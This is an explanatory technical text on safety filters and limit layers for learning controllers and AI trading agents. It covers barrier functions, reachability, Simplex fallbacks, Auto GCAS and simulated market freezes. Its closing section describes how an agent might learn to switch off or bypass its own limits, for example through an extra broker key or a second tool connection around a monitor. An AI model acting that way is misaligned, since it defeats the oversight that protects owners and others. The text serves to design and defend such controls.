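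The same reasoning turns the agent's loss limit into a limit on exposure. Let *h* be the unused part of the $2,000. Assume that prices move at most 4 percent between checks and that the agent can adjust its position at each check at no cost. If *E* is the exposure, the worst loss before the next check is 0.04*E*. If the owner allows a share *c* of *h* to be lost in one step, then

*E* ≤ *c* × *h*/0.04.

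| Unused loss limit | Highest exposure if all of *h* may be lost (*c* = 1) | Highest exposure if half may be lost (*c* = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| $1,000 | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| $500 | $12,500 | $6,250 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 |

The filter sometimes has to act when the agent proposes nothing, so checking only new orders is not enough. Suppose the agent holds $50,000 of shares and the price falls by 2 percent. The agent has lost $1,000, its shares are worth $49,000, and its highest permitted exposure is now $25,000. The permitted action closest to doing nothing is to sell $24,000 of shares.

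With *c* = 1, a single 4 percent fall at full exposure uses up the whole limit, and the agent cannot hold shares for the rest of the day. With *c* = ½, three such falls in a row leave $250 of the limit, so the agent can keep trading with a smaller position.

The guarantee holds only if the actual move is no larger than the assumed move. A 10 percent jump on $50,000 loses $5,000, which is $3,000 over the limit. If only half of *h* may be lost, exposure falls to $25,000, but the same jump still loses $2,500, which is $500 over. This stricter rule keeps losses within the limit for moves of up to 8 percent, because halving *c* has the same effect on exposure as doubling the assumed move.

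Checking more often usually justifies assuming a smaller price move between checks, which allows a larger position. But it does not help if news arrives while the market is closed and the price opens 10 percent lower. The table also assumes that the agent can sell at once. If selling takes longer, the highest safe exposure is lower, as with the two blocks of shares.

Hsu and colleagues describe such assumptions as part of a system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. An owner who can't justify the 4 percent figure for a particular share has no guarantee for that share. The separate $50,000 cap on exposure is also worth keeping, because if the agent gained $1,000 in the morning and the owner added this to *h*, the formula alone would permit $75,000.

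### Reachability and predictive filters

If a builder cannot find a suitable *h* by hand, software can compute the safe set or check each proposed action by simulating what could follow it.

| Method | What it computes | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | The permitted action closest to the proposal | A valid *h* and a model of the system | Finding *h* |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | The largest safe set and the safest action in each state | A model and bounds on disturbances | Computation grows exponentially with the number of variables |
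| Set-based reachability | Every state that could follow one proposal | A model, bounds on disturbances, a fallback controller and a small region known to be safe | Refuses some safe actions, especially if the fallback is weak |
| Predictive safety filter | A plan that leads from the proposal to a safe region | A model, a bound on its error and a small region known to be safe | Solving an optimisation problem at every step |

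*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* resembles the backward deletion of states that produces a shield. The program treats disturbances such as wind and modelling error as an opponent and works backwards in time:

*V*ₖ(*x*) = min{*g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*ₖ₊₁(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*))}.

Here *g* is the current margin before failure, *f* is the model's next state, *u* is the action, and *d* is the disturbance. The value *V* is the smallest margin the system will reach if it acts as safely as possible against the worst disturbances. After enough backward steps, *V* normally stops changing, and the states where *V* is zero or positive form the largest possible safe set.

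The filter passes a proposal if *V* would still be at least zero after the worst disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the safest action. No filter with the same guarantee can intervene less. But if the learner keeps proposing actions that move the system towards the edge of the safe set, repeated switching between its actions and the filter's can make the machine move erratically. When *V* is smooth enough, a builder can use it as a barrier function to get gentler corrections.

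Programs often store *V* on a grid. With 100 points for each variable, a system with six variables needs a trillion values. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. A drone's position, velocity and orientation together exceed that limit, so the designer has to simplify the model or accept an approximation.

*Set-based reachability* avoids this by examining one proposal at a time. The program calculates every state the system could reach if it took the proposed action and then followed a fallback controller, under any disturbance within the assumed bounds. The proposal passes if none of these states is a failure and every path ends in a region known to be safe, such as standing still. Musau and colleagues use a similar calculation for a one-tenth-scale racing car.

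This method can work without a complete map. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a robot enters an unfamiliar building. The filter allows an action only if the robot could still brake to a stop afterward within the space its sensors have found to be free. This protects the robot from fixed obstacles it has not yet seen, as long as its sensors never mark an occupied space as free.

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a new backup plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) describe one in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*.

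1. The program looks for a plan of *N* actions that respects every limit and ends in a region where a simple controller can keep the system safe. Among such plans, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the proposal.
2. If it finds a plan, the system carries out the first action. When the proposal is safe, this is the proposal itself.
3. If it finds none, it plans again over a shorter period. The rest of the previous plan still leads to the safe region, so a solution exists.
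4. If the system reaches the safe region before a full plan is available again, the simple controller takes over.

Because the model is imperfect, the program plans with tighter limits than the real ones. The reduction grows with each step into the future according to

ε(1 − ρ^(*i*/2))/(1 − ρ^(1/2)),

where *i* is the step, ε sets the size of the reduction and ρ describes how well control can correct a deviation. With the settings in their test (ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99), the limits shrink by 2 percent at the first step and by 38 percent at the twentieth. The program also keeps its plans within conditions where the model is sufficiently certain.

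In the test, a learner had to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging down to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees. The filter started with data only from near the hanging position. The pendulum reached upright after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking the limits in any of them. The same learning policy broke them without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. A pendulum has only two state variables, so the test shows that the method can work but is little evidence that it works on complex machines.

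Even small errors in the model can leave a predictive filter without a valid plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, therefore add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, because it penalises breaking the limits instead of forbidding it. Its solutions guide the system back to states where the original filter works again, but the system may be outside its limits while it recovers.

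Hsu and colleagues show that the same argument can justify all of these filters. Each action a filter allows leaves the system in a state from which some fallback can keep it safe, so a safe option will also exist at the next step. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chooses its proposals, so it still holds after retraining as long as the system model and its bounds are correct.

The equipment must also meet the proof's assumptions, including those about timing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists four requirements: recent state estimates with justified error bounds, control deadlines that the filter meets, corrections the machine can make, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. At 20 metres per second, a position reading 0.2 seconds old is wrong by 4 metres. In the braking example, the actual value of *h* would then be 4 metres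 lower than the value the filter calculates.

### Learning the dynamics during training

All these methods need a model, and for many machines nobody has an accurate one. The model can be learned from data, but the trusted part of the system then includes a learned component. Suppose the trading agent's owner replaces the fixed 4 percent with a neural network's forecast of the largest price move. On a calm day the forecast might be 2 percent, and the formula would then permit an exposure of $100,000. If the price fell by 4 percent, the agent would lose $4,000, twice its limit, even though the filter had applied the formula correctly.

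One way to reduce this risk is to use a model that also estimates its own uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this with *Gaussian processes*, a statistical method whose predictions become less certain further from the data. The paper's system starts with a simple backup controller and a region that the controller is known never to leave.

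For each action the learner proposes, the program predicts one step under that action and then several steps under the backup controller. Each prediction is an ellipsoid of possible states. The proposal passes if all the ellipsoids stay within the limits and the last one lies inside the backup controller's region. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

The designer chooses how much risk to accept at each step so that the total over a whole run stays below a bound. For example, a risk of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to at most 10 percent. This avoids thresholds that look small for each action but allow a large total risk.

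The researchers tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each. The table gives the average reward at the end of training for five of the tasks and, in brackets, the probability of staying safe. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are the training methods that limit average cost.

| Task | Gaussian-process filter | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
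| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Steer around an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Drive along a road under a speed limit | 23.0 (100%) | 22.9 (97.4%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Hop forward on one leg without falling | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The filtered system had no violations at the end of training on any of the ten tasks. CPO achieved this on two and PPO-Lagrangian on one. But neither method had a backup controller or a region computed in advance, so the comparison favours the filter. On the moving-pole task, the filter was also so conservative that the system missed most of the available reward.

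Two details make the results less impressive. Early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data, the filtered system broke its limits. On the hopping task, the filter intervened at every step, so the learner never controlled the robot. The robot earned its 1,000 points for staying upright under the backup controller. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such results to the backup controller and the small region in which they could verify it. Computing larger regions for machines with many variables and ground contact remains an open problem.

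The proof also assumes that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated and that the predicted states follow a normal distribution closely enough. In the simplest obstacle task, 13 of 21 prediction steps failed a statistical test of normality. The researchers consider the deviations mostly negligible, and with 5,000 samples per step even slight deviations can cause a failure. However, most of the tasks allowed a risk of only 1 in 100,000 per step, so the guarantee depends on the probability of very rare outcomes. A normal approximation can be badly wrong about these even when it fits well overall.

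The check is also too slow for a real machine that must react several times a second. On the pole-balancing task, one check took 1.7 seconds when the program looked 20 steps ahead and 6.5 seconds when it looked 100 steps ahead. Testing 5,000 random futures instead took 36 and 116 seconds, respectively.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sets out how, in systems with distinct states, the safety guarantee weakens as less is known in advance. If the designer knows the exact transition probabilities, the safety bound holds from the start of training. If the program estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns only a risk score, with no model, the proof shows that the score eventually converges, but this gives no protection while the score is still wrong.

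### Filters that rely on learned images of the world

Robots that navigate by camera often use a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how this state will change after each action. A filter trained on those predictions inherits their errors. If the world model predicts that a dangerous action will turn out well, the filter will intervene too late.

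Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a simulated car's world model on 1,500 drives and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Cars with earlier types of filter hit an obstacle. One of these filters compared the predictions of several networks and treated disagreement as a sign of danger, but disagreement stayed low throughout the zone because networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake.

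Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with the next camera observation. When the errors grow, it considers a wider range of states around the next prediction and evaluates the proposed action by the least safe of them. The errors rose at once in the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time. This only works if a harmless error comes before a dangerous one. If the slippery patch had been right beside the obstacle, the first bad prediction could have come too late for the filter to steer the car away.

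Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the range that the filter considers. If a designer sets its two error allowances at 10 and 5 percent and its adaptation rate at 0.05, the bound for a run of 1,000 steps is about 17 percent of steps. The bound holds only with a chosen probability, and only for runs similar to those used for calibration. Because a single bad step can cause a crash, this bound is much weaker than a guarantee that the car will stay in the safe set.

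A different approach is to calibrate the filter's decisions on known unsafe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a filter that gives each action a danger score and refuses it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the designer has 199 unsafe examples not used in training and wants the filter to accept at most 5 percent of unsafe actions. The threshold is then the tenth-lowest score among the examples. A new unsafe action has at most a 5 percent chance of scoring below it, even if the scoring network is poor.

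This calibration guarantee requires new unsafe actions to come from the same distribution as the examples. It therefore holds only for a learner whose dangerous proposals resemble those in the calibration data, whereas a filter with a known model has a guarantee that holds for any learner. The limit layer is still separate software, but its guarantee depends on the learner, because retraining can change the learner's proposals and the designer would then have to calibrate the filter again.

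A poor scoring network also makes the filter refuse more safe actions. Sometimes better scoring cannot help, because the world model gives a safe situation and a dangerous one the same latent state. Mootz and colleagues measure this by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If 200 of 1,000 safe examples share a cell with an unsafe one, any filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 20 percent of the safe examples to catch every unsafe one. In their navigation task, a separate network trained only to recognise danger had the least overlap between safe and unsafe examples of the three designs. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals.

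Hsu and colleagues describe how a network can learn the fallback controller while the filter uses a known model with bounded errors to check that this fallback would bring the system to safety. If the network has learned badly, the filter rejects more proposed actions, but the safety guarantee does not depend on the network being right. It does require a trustworthy model, which is easier to obtain for a car's brakes than for a crowded street seen through a camera.

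## Deciding what happens when a limit is reached

The designer has to decide in advance what the system will do when it reaches a limit. A safety filter that can calculate the nearest safe action can substitute it for an unsafe proposal, but many limit layers cannot calculate one. A system can also reach some limits without proposing any action. The trading agent, for example, can lose more than $2,000 in a day while it does nothing.

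### Six responses

| Response | Example | What makes it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | Reject an order that would take exposure past $50,000 | The system stays safe if nothing new happens |
| Reduce it | Buy 100 shares instead of 300 | The smaller action is safe, and any actions that depend on it shrink too |
| Freeze | Accept no orders for ten minutes | The system can stay as it is, and the freeze covers orders already on their way |
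| Hand over | Let a simple program brake the car | The fallback controller works from the current state and takes over early enough |
| Unwind | Sell the shares | Someone will buy them at a tolerable price, even if others are selling |
| Ask a person | Hold a large refund for approval | The system can wait safely, and the person has the time and information to decide |

Blocking a command can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. When the limit layer blocks a trading order, the account stays as it was, but a car may leave the road if the layer blocks a steering command on a bend.

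Reducing an action can also increase risk. If the agent sells two puts and buys two others to cap its loss, a limit layer that halves only the purchase leaves one of the sold puts uncovered. This raises the worst-case loss, so the layer has to halve both the sale and the purchase.

Some actions cannot be reversed. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The controller cannot remove insulin from the body, so its fallback can only switch off the pump. The limit layer must therefore forecast what a dose will do and block an unsafe one before blood sugar falls.

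Asking a person to approve the action works for a refund, because the customer can wait, but not for a decision that must be made within a second. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, add that reviewers tend to accept wrong advice from machines, and that automation leaves operators out of practice when they have to take over. Human approval therefore makes most sense for actions that are irreversible, large or unfamiliar, provided there are few enough for the reviewer to stay alert.

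### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for handing over control is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed before learned controllers were common. It has three parts:

- The *advanced controller* performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. In a system that learns, this is the learning component.
- The *baseline controller* is simpler, and engineers have verified it. This is the fallback controller.
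- The *decision module* chooses which of the two controls the equipment. This is the limit layer.

The fallback cannot rescue the system from every state. Phan and colleagues define its *recoverable region* as the largest set of states *R* that contains no failure and that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the system takes action *a* in state *s*, and β(*s*) is the fallback's action, then

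*s* in *R* implies *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) in *R*.

The decision module must switch to the fallback whenever the learner's proposal would lead to a state outside *R*.

The recoverable region can be smaller than the safe set because it includes only states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. A car that could steer around an obstacle is in the safe set, but if its fallback can only brake, it may already be outside the recoverable region. A weak fallback therefore leads to more interventions.

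### When the fallback must take over

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s approaches a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The decision module checks the car every 0.5 seconds, and between checks the learner might accelerate the car at 2 m/s².

From 20 m/s, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The module has to intervene before the gap shrinks to 40 metres, to allow for what the learner could do before the next check.

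1. In 0.5 seconds the car could travel 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres.
2. Its speed could rise to 20 + 2 × 0.5 = 21 m/s.
3. From that speed it needs 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 metres to stop.

The fallback must therefore take over before the gap falls below 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres. If the gap were 54 metres and the module left the learner in control, the car could be 43.75 metres from the obstacle at the next check. Full braking from there would still end in a collision at almost 2 m/s.

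In general, for speed *v*, acceleration *a*, braking rate *b* and checking interval Δ*t*, the threshold is

*v*Δ*t* + ½*a*Δ*t*² + (*v* + *a*Δ*t*)²/(2*b*).

Checking every 0.1 seconds would lower the threshold to 42.8 metres. A wet road that halved the braking rate would raise it to 98.45 metres, so a threshold calculated for dry roads would be too short in the rain. The formula also assumes that the brakes respond at once. If they took 0.3 seconds, the car would travel about 6 metres further.

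The module can intervene less often if it tests the actual proposal instead of the worst possible one. If the learner proposes holding its speed for the next half second, the car would travel 10 metres and then need 40 to stop, so the module could leave the learner in control down to a gap of 50 metres. This works only if the car carries out the command exactly. Phan and colleagues describe both approaches and a third, for uncertain systems, that calculates every state the system could reach before the next check.

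Simplex switches controllers all at once, whereas a barrier function would slow the car gradually. The sudden switch makes the stop harder on passengers but leaves engineers with less to verify.

### Handing control back

In the original design, a learned controller that made one unrecoverable proposal stayed disabled until a person turned it back on. That is reasonable if such a proposal means the controller is broken, but the controller may be wrong in one unusual situation and useful everywhere else.

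Phan and colleagues require a wider margin for returning control to the learner than for taking it away. If the system returned control as soon as the learner's proposal would be safe, it could stay at the boundary and switch back and forth at every check.

Their main example is a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. It needs 0.2 metres to stop at that speed, and the designers add 0.21 metres for clearance and for gaps between its sensors. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the proposed action would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The learner regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, far enough that the fallback will not be needed again for several steps. Another option is to simulate the learner for a short period and return control to it if it would not trigger the fallback.

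The learner can also improve while it waits. In *Neural Simplex*, the learner keeps proposing actions that the rover does not carry out. The software simulates the result of each one, heavily penalizes any that would have triggered the fallback, and updates the learner's network.

Phan and colleagues ran the rover 10,000 times. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs, which provided about 71,000 updates. They then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions.

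| | Before retraining | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Made an unrecoverable proposal | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million steps of ordinary training, probably because they came from situations where the learner had gone wrong. But the obstacles never moved, so some of the improvement may be specific to that course.

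For the artificial pancreas, the researchers deliberately started with a badly trained network. It triggered the fallback in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Even so, the safety argument depends on the fallback and the decision module. Eight failures in 1,000 runs would be far too many for a rover with no other protection.

### Checking a stored recovery plan

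Simplex requires a fallback that is proven safe from every state in its region, and for complicated machines nobody may know how to build one. *Black-Box Simplex* replaces this proof with a check of one plan at a time.

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. A planner, which can itself be an unverified neural network, adds a sequence of actions that should bring the system to lasting safety.
3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and the system takes the first action.
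4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system takes the next action from the last plan that passed.

The system needs a safe plan at the start. After that, the module replaces that plan only with another safe plan, so there is always one to follow. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filters are based on the same reasoning, but in this design the plan can come from any program.

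Lasting safety means different things for different machines. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines controlled by software), Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, and a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site. A group of fast aircraft cannot stop, but until people intervene, they could fly in circles that do not cross.

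In an earlier paper, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, the same group (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on simulated F-16 fighters that had to cross a circle from opposite sides. The recovery plans came from neural networks that imitate a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had mostly analysed that system with two aircraft.

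With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, which required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while adding the module kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The aircraft ended up flying in a pattern something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

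The module also interfered less in an easy case. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept them 5,342 feet apart, which meant long detours. The checked system let them pass 1,600 feet apart.

These tests used simulations without wind or other disturbances, so the decision module could check each plan by simulating it once. A real aircraft would need a check that covers every disturbance within some range, which is hard to compute for a system with 240 variables. The check would also have to finish within the two seconds between actions. The software simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so a single processor handling all fifteen in turn could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight in that time, while crossing the circle takes almost two minutes.

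Falling back to the stored plan can also keep a system safe but prevent it from completing its task. Sheikhi and colleagues simulated robots that had to swap places across a circle. When one pair was at risk, the module switched every robot to its recovery plan, which moved them all away from their targets. Each time control returned to the original controller, the same conflict arose again. With 13 or more robots, none reached its target.

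Their remedy is to switch as few robots as possible. The module replaces one robot's actions with that robot's stored plan, checks whether the combination is safe, and replaces another's if the check fails. In the worst case, it switches every robot to its stored plan, which is already known to be safe. With this change, 94 percent of robots reached their targets in groups of 13, and 59 percent did in groups of 16. However, the module may have to run its check many times in one step.

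### A driving system with an unreliable fallback

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when the fallback has faults of its own. The experiments used the CARLA driving simulator, with a learned driver that steers by camera and a slower autopilot as the fallback. They compared five arrangements, each run 30 times on each of four tracks. The table gives the number of runs, out of 120 for each arrangement, in which the car failed to complete the track.

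| Arrangement | No faults | One camera covered |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 32 | 72 |
| Fallback alone | 30 | 30 |
| Simplex that never returns control | 31 | 31 |
| Simplex that returns control when the next step looks better | 3 | 33 |
| Dynamic Simplex | 1 | 6 |

On one track, the fallback and the version of Simplex that never returns control both failed in all 30 runs, while the learned driver completed the track in 29 runs. A designer who assumed the simpler controller was safer would have made the car perform worse there.

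Dynamic Simplex uses different tests for switching to the fallback and for switching back. It switches to the fallback as soon as that looks better for the next step, because delay could be dangerous. Before it returns control to the learning component, it simulates many possible futures, including changes in weather, traffic and camera faults. Written rules also prevent it from returning control at intersections, on roundabouts or during lane changes. When no sensors failed, it returned control roughly half to two-thirds as often as the version that looked only one step ahead. With a camera covered, the difference was smaller, and on two of the four tracks Dynamic Simplex returned control more often.

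The improvement is not guaranteed, because the decision module relies on a neural network's estimates of each controller's collision risk, learned from records of more than 100,000 simulated runs. Luo and colleagues say that a real vehicle would also need switching conditions derived from a proof that the fallback is safe.

### Pulling up an F-16

The strongest evidence from actual use comes from the F-16, where the unverified controller is the pilot. A fighter pilot who is disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious from high acceleration may crash a working aircraft into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities.

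The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software that pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground. It runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, so it does not have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or mistaken. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.18 percent at 95 percent confidence. By 2016 the software was on more than 600 F-16s.

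*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) described the system's fourth confirmed save. The blog Fighter Sweep, describing what appears to be the same incident, reports that the system began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and that less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery. An aircraft diving vertically at that speed would cover 8,760 feet in about 8 seconds, which leaves no time to ask anyone for approval.

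The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while in *Auto GCAS* its maker, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes of this type. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week. The news site NEWSru.co.il reports in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) that Israel will soon add it to its F-16s.

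Learned controllers now also fly F-16s. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the first flight of a standard F-16 that the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, modified so that an AI agent can fly it. The aircraft's core software is unchanged, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. The pilot is the fallback, which works only while the pilot is conscious and paying attention. If such an aircraft also has an automatic recovery system, only the pilot should be able to override it, because an agent with that ability could switch off its own limit.

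### When many agents reach a limit together

When a trading agent reaches a risk limit and sells its shares, it lowers the price for everyone else who holds them, so a response that works for one agent can be wrong when hundreds use it. Wang and Saxena tested this in a simulated market.

The researchers first gave three language models, which the paper calls Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini, many similar cases, each with a holding of 300 shares and recent prices. Half of the cases also included an unsourced headline about a government investigation of the company. With the headline, Luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money.

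The researchers then put up to 800 agents that behave like these models into a market for one share with a true value of $100. Each second, the price changes by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise,

where λ starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise fivefold when prices are volatile. Other traders know the true value. For every dollar the price is below it, they buy 80 shares a second. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, which is how long a popular trading agent took in the researchers' measurements.

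The market received one of three shocks: the fake headline, a moderate sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes. The larger sale caused a crash about as deep as the "flash crash" of 2010. The table gives the deepest fall, in percent, averaged over 50 runs with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| | Fake headline | Moderate sale | Large crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
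| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The agents nearly doubled the large crash because they sold as the price fell. The *freeze* stops their new orders for ten minutes when the price falls unusually fast within a minute. A written rule triggers it without input from the language model. The *hard limits* cap each agent at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of the value of a full position.

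The hard limits were less effective against the headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6 percent of those runs still ended in a flash crash. The first sharp fall triggered the freeze, which stopped pending orders. Not every model needed these controls in every case. Gemini agents deepened the large crash only to 10.8 percent, and Luna agents did not deepen it at all.

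### Why selling at the limit made things worse

Many traders would respond to a 3 percent loss by selling, which is what a stop-loss order does. When Wang and Saxena replaced the trading halt with stop-losses at the same threshold, 400 of 450 shocks ended in a collapse, with the price falling by more than half. The stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze, so it did not help in the large crash, where all 150 runs collapsed.

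If most agents bought at about $100, their stop-losses trigger at about $97. At that price, 400 agents have 120,000 shares to sell, but the other traders buy only 240 shares a second, which is less than one agent's position. Each sale lowers the price further and triggers more stop-losses.

This seems to conflict with Barton and colleagues' finding that their agents would have done better with an automatic exit after a 2 percent loss. But they calculated this from recorded prices, which the exits could not affect. A stop-loss can help one trader when few others in the market use the same rule, and still be a bad default for a popular agent with hundreds of copies.

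An agent that halts keeps its shares, so it can still lose money if the price falls. Keeping them usually turns out well in the simulation, because the true value stays at $100 and the price recovers. Wang and Saxena also tested a case in which the true value fell by 8 percent. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their investors ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value.

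The investors still lost the 8 percent. An owner with $50,000 of shares would lose $4,000, twice the daily limit, and no halt could prevent it. An owner who relies on halting therefore has to keep the position small enough to bear a fall without selling. Borrowed money makes this harder, because the broker or exchange may sell the position anyway.

Selling gradually is a partial remedy. When agents split each sale into four orders, the headline no longer caused a flash crash with 200 agents, but it still caused one in every run with 400 or more.

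### False halts and other costs

A freeze that reacts to sharp price moves will sometimes react to harmless ones. In an hour without any shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. If each freeze lasted ten minutes, the Gemini agents would spend about 24 minutes of every hour frozen. Raising the trigger from three standard deviations to five reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5. With this higher trigger and the hard limits in place, the price fall after each shock stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the fall in a market without agents.

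The position cap can also block useful trades. Because the agents started with 300 shares, a cap of 300 prevented them from buying any more. With the freeze and this cap, the Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour fell from 9.8 to 4.1 percent of their holdings. A cap of 600 shares restored their trading with almost no loss of protection.

Existing exchange rules were not a substitute for these controls. American exchanges pause trading in a large company's stock when its price stays too far from its average over the previous five minutes. After the fake headline, the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, and trading did not pause in any of 300 runs. In the large crash, trading did pause, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9 percent.

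Faster models would not solve the problem either. When the DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, they deepened the large crash to 35.9 percent. The freeze must be fast, and it can be because it needs only a price and a clock. None of the 15 academic trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed described a halt that works without waiting for a language model.

The exact numbers depend on the market. The simulation has one thinly traded share, and most runs use agents that share one model and one prompt. In a market five times as deep, the headline caused a crash in every run only with about 1,500 agents. When each agent ran on its own schedule of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of headline runs, though 600 did so in 97 percent. Across 15 variations of the market and the agents, 400 DeepSeek agents always deepened the large crash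 by at least 3.5 percentage points. The freeze and hard limits together kept every fall within 1.1 points of what it would have been without the agents.

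## Keeping the learner from changing or bypassing the limits

A freeze or a fallback controller helps only if the learning component cannot switch it off or bypass it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so an agent with access to its own settings may learn to change them if that helps it finish tasks, even if it has no motive to escape the limits. A software fault, or an attacker who takes control of the agent, can also disable or bypass these safeguards.

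### Three requirements from computer security

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the *reference monitor*, the part of a computer system that checks each attempt by a program to use a protected resource such as a file or device. Every attempt must pass through the monitor, no program may tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test. A limit layer needs the same three properties, and a reviewer can ask whether it has each one.

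- *Can the learner affect anything without going through the check?* For the trading agent, the reviewer would find every copy of the key that the broker accepts. If the agent has one, it can send orders directly, and the $50,000 cap applies only to the orders that happen to go through the limit layer.
- *What can the learner write to?* The list should not include the limit layer's code, the file that contains the $50,000 figure, the record of current holdings or the command that restarts the layer.
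- *Can somebody examine everything the check depends on?* Comparing an order with a cap takes a few lines of code, but those lines rely on a price feed, a record of holdings and an operating system.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a monitor for language-model agents that aims to meet all three requirements. ARM sits between the agent and its tools, runs in a separate process and applies fixed rules in four layers, any of which can block a request. Whether every action passes through ARM depends on the installation. If somebody later gives the agent a second connection to the same tools, the agent can bypass ARM even though ARM still works as before.

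Keeping the monitor small is the hardest requirement to meet. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that run commands on a computer. It runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, observes what it does, and keeps the changes only if they comply with 24 rules. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove seven properties of these rules. One is that data labelled secret never leaves the local network, whatever sequence of permitted actions the agent takes.

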